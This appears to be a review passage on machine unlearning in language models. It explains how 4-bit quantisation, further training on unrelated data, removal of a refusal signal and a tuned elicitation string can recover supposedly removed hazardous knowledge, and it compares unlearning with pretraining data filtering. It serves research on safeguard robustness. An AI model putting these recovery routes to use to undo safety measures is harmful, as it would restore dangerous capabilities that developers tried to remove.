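Developers often store a finished model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called *quantisation*. In 4-bit storage, each weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) explains that rounding erases a change to a weight exactly when the old and new weights round to the same value. Whether a change survives therefore depends on where the weight starts as well as how far it moves. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both round to 0.4 and the change disappears. If it moves a weight the same distance from 0.44 to 0.46, the rounded value changes from 0.4 to 0.5. A weight that starts at exactly 0.40 has to move by half a step, or 0.05, before it rounds differently.

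If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, the chance that a small change alters a weight's rounded value is the size of the change divided by the rounding step. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that existing unlearning methods made changes 47 to 828 times smaller than a 4-bit step, so only about 0.1% to 2% of them would alter the rounded value. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared the weights directly and found that over 99.9% rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

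*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding their weights to 4 bits. These averages cover only unlearning methods that also protect the model's other abilities. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so any specific content that returns must already have been in the weights.

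Results from 2026 are less consistent. The table compares two studies that applied gradient ascent with a retain loss to Llama-2-7B. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's text matches the true text or answer.

| Study, forget set and task | Original, full precision | Original, 4-bit | Unlearned, full precision | Unlearned, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Mehreen, news: continue a passage | 42.2 | 36.2 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
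| Same, news: answer questions | 64.4 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 49.5 |
| Abitante and colleagues, news: continue a passage | 56.9 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 42.1 |
| Same, news: answer questions | 63.7 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| Same, books: continue a passage | 99.7 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, books: answer questions | 47.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 28.8 |

In Mishra and Mehreen's test, rounding restored most of what the model had seemed to forget. But unlearning had damaged the model generally, and rounding reversed that damage too, raising the score on the retained material from 0.7 to 49.0.

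Abitante and colleagues removed little of the news to begin with. They eliminated word-for-word recall of the books, and rounding did not bring it back. Rounding did not raise the forgetting score of any of their standard methods by more than 1.4 points.

Sadhu and colleagues also got mixed results with existing methods on the WMDP hazard benchmark. The effect of rounding on accuracy ranged from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 13.3. In the largest recovery, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.0% to 40.3%, about halfway back to its original 53.7%.

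### Unlearning that withstands rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Sadhu and colleagues select the roughly 3% of weights that seem most responsible for the unwanted answers, then enlarge any change too small to survive rounding. On one part of WMDP, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and rounding lowered it further to 39.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the forgetting was only partial. Accuracy on related questions the model was meant to keep answering correctly also fell, from 76.3% to 52.3%.

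Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which can be trained in larger steps. They then merge it into the model before rounding. In their best result, both forgetting scores for the books stayed at or near zero after rounding, and the score on retained material was 50.3, about the same as the original model's after rounding. With another unlearning method, the add-on lowered the full-precision score on retained material from 60.3 to 41.8. On the news articles, the approach that worked best on the books removed very little.

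Ranjan and colleagues change only the layers that affect the forget set much more than the retain set. On a small Llama model, the model's memorisation score still rose from 12.4 at full precision to 24.4 at 4 bits, while its score for retained knowledge fell from 29.0 to 20.4. Mishra and Mehreen penalise the model when its outputs on the forget set stay too close to the original model's. In their news results, this gave almost no protection. After the weights were rounded, the score for continuing passages was between 24.2 and 37.0, depending on the settings, compared with 24.4 without the penalty.

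*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results, with memorisation of both news and books staying low after the model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. However, this shows only that enough of the weight changes were large enough to survive rounding, and a large change can suppress knowledge without erasing it.

### Apparent and genuine recovery

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher took six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn a hazardous subject by a different method, and trained them on school mathematics problems. The clearest recovery was in a version whose unlearning had scrambled its activations on the subject. Although the mathematics problems could not have taught it the subject, its accuracy on the relevant benchmark rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its general knowledge fell slightly.

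Scores also rose in the other versions, but two of the increases are doubtful. The researcher counted only five of the six versions as recoveries because the sixth wrote incoherent text. In one of the five, the general knowledge score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training may mainly have repaired broader damage.

The researcher then read answers that had changed from wrong to right. Most came from a different recovery test, which removed a pattern linked to the forgotten subject from the activations of two model versions. Only 40% of the newly correct answers in one version and 47% in the other came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the mathematics training had similar results.

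Damage from unlearning, rather than the recovery test, caused some of these poor explanations. Even on questions the same two versions had answered correctly throughout, only 63% and 60% of the explanations looked genuine.

The experiment also tested whether unlearning works by teaching a model to refuse. Only one version had a clear internal refusal signal, and removing that signal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but recovered none of the missing knowledge. At least in that version, unlearning and refusal depended on different mechanisms, so a test that bypasses one may miss content hidden by the other.

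### Why forced choices overstate recovery

The benchmark in this experiment used *forced-choice* scoring, in which a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and records the most probable one, even if the model would have written something else. For example, if a damaged model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.2%, each of the other three letters 0.1%, and nonsense the remaining 99.5%, the question is still marked correct.

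In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method affects accuracy. Before each question, they placed a string of text tuned to bring out knowledge the model had supposedly unlearned. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% on the same questions when they checked what the model wrote. This gap is separate from the tendency of multiple-choice questions to suppress refusals.

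The tuned string may also have supplied some of the answers itself. Feng and colleagues calculate that it could carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The string therefore had room for those answers, though this does not prove that it contained them.

Further training can also raise a model's test score without restoring any knowledge. Feng and colleagues used a benchmark about invented authors, published after the release of the model they tested. Training the model on questions about some of these authors improved its answers to questions about the others. The model could not have known anything about them, so the questions must have shared patterns that pointed to the right options. As with relearning tests, a model that never had the knowledge can serve as a control.

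### Keeping knowledge out of the training text

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch are controls of this kind. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with one hazardous subject, which were about 8% of the main training documents. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the other, they kept documents flagged in the last phase of training if a small classifier rated them harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

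When the test did not list the answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the subject. Their resistance to further training on it held for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores, but training on the same articles quickly undid a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when the subject comes up.

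Unlike the unlearned Llama versions, the filtered models therefore did not regain the knowledge when trained on something else. They were not permanently ignorant, though. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the subject. Similarly, a model that had never read about caffeine limits could find the figure of 400 milligrams in a leaflet pasted into the conversation. Adding the activation-scrambling safeguard stopped models from using supplied text in this way, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

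These results come from fairly small models that were not trained as assistants, and the tests used only multiple-choice questions on one subject. They show how models that lack certain knowledge respond to further training, but not how an assistant would talk about a subject it had never learned.

### Facts are easier to filter than habits

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien's team tested one such family of models, filtering did not consistently make safety training harder to undo.

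They suggest that the difference depends on what each behaviour requires. A model can give a precise technical fact only if it has learned it, and such a fact usually appears in only a small share of documents. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without precise knowledge, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid such behaviour. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results.

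The same reasoning suggests that filtering would work poorly on the tone, opinions and biases discussed earlier. A filter can search for the names of a few chemicals, but hedging uses words such as "may" and "however", which appear in all kinds of documents. Removing an opinion about a government would probably also remove facts about that government. A filter for racist text would leave in ordinary uses of colour words, even if a model learned from them to pair "black" with "guilty".
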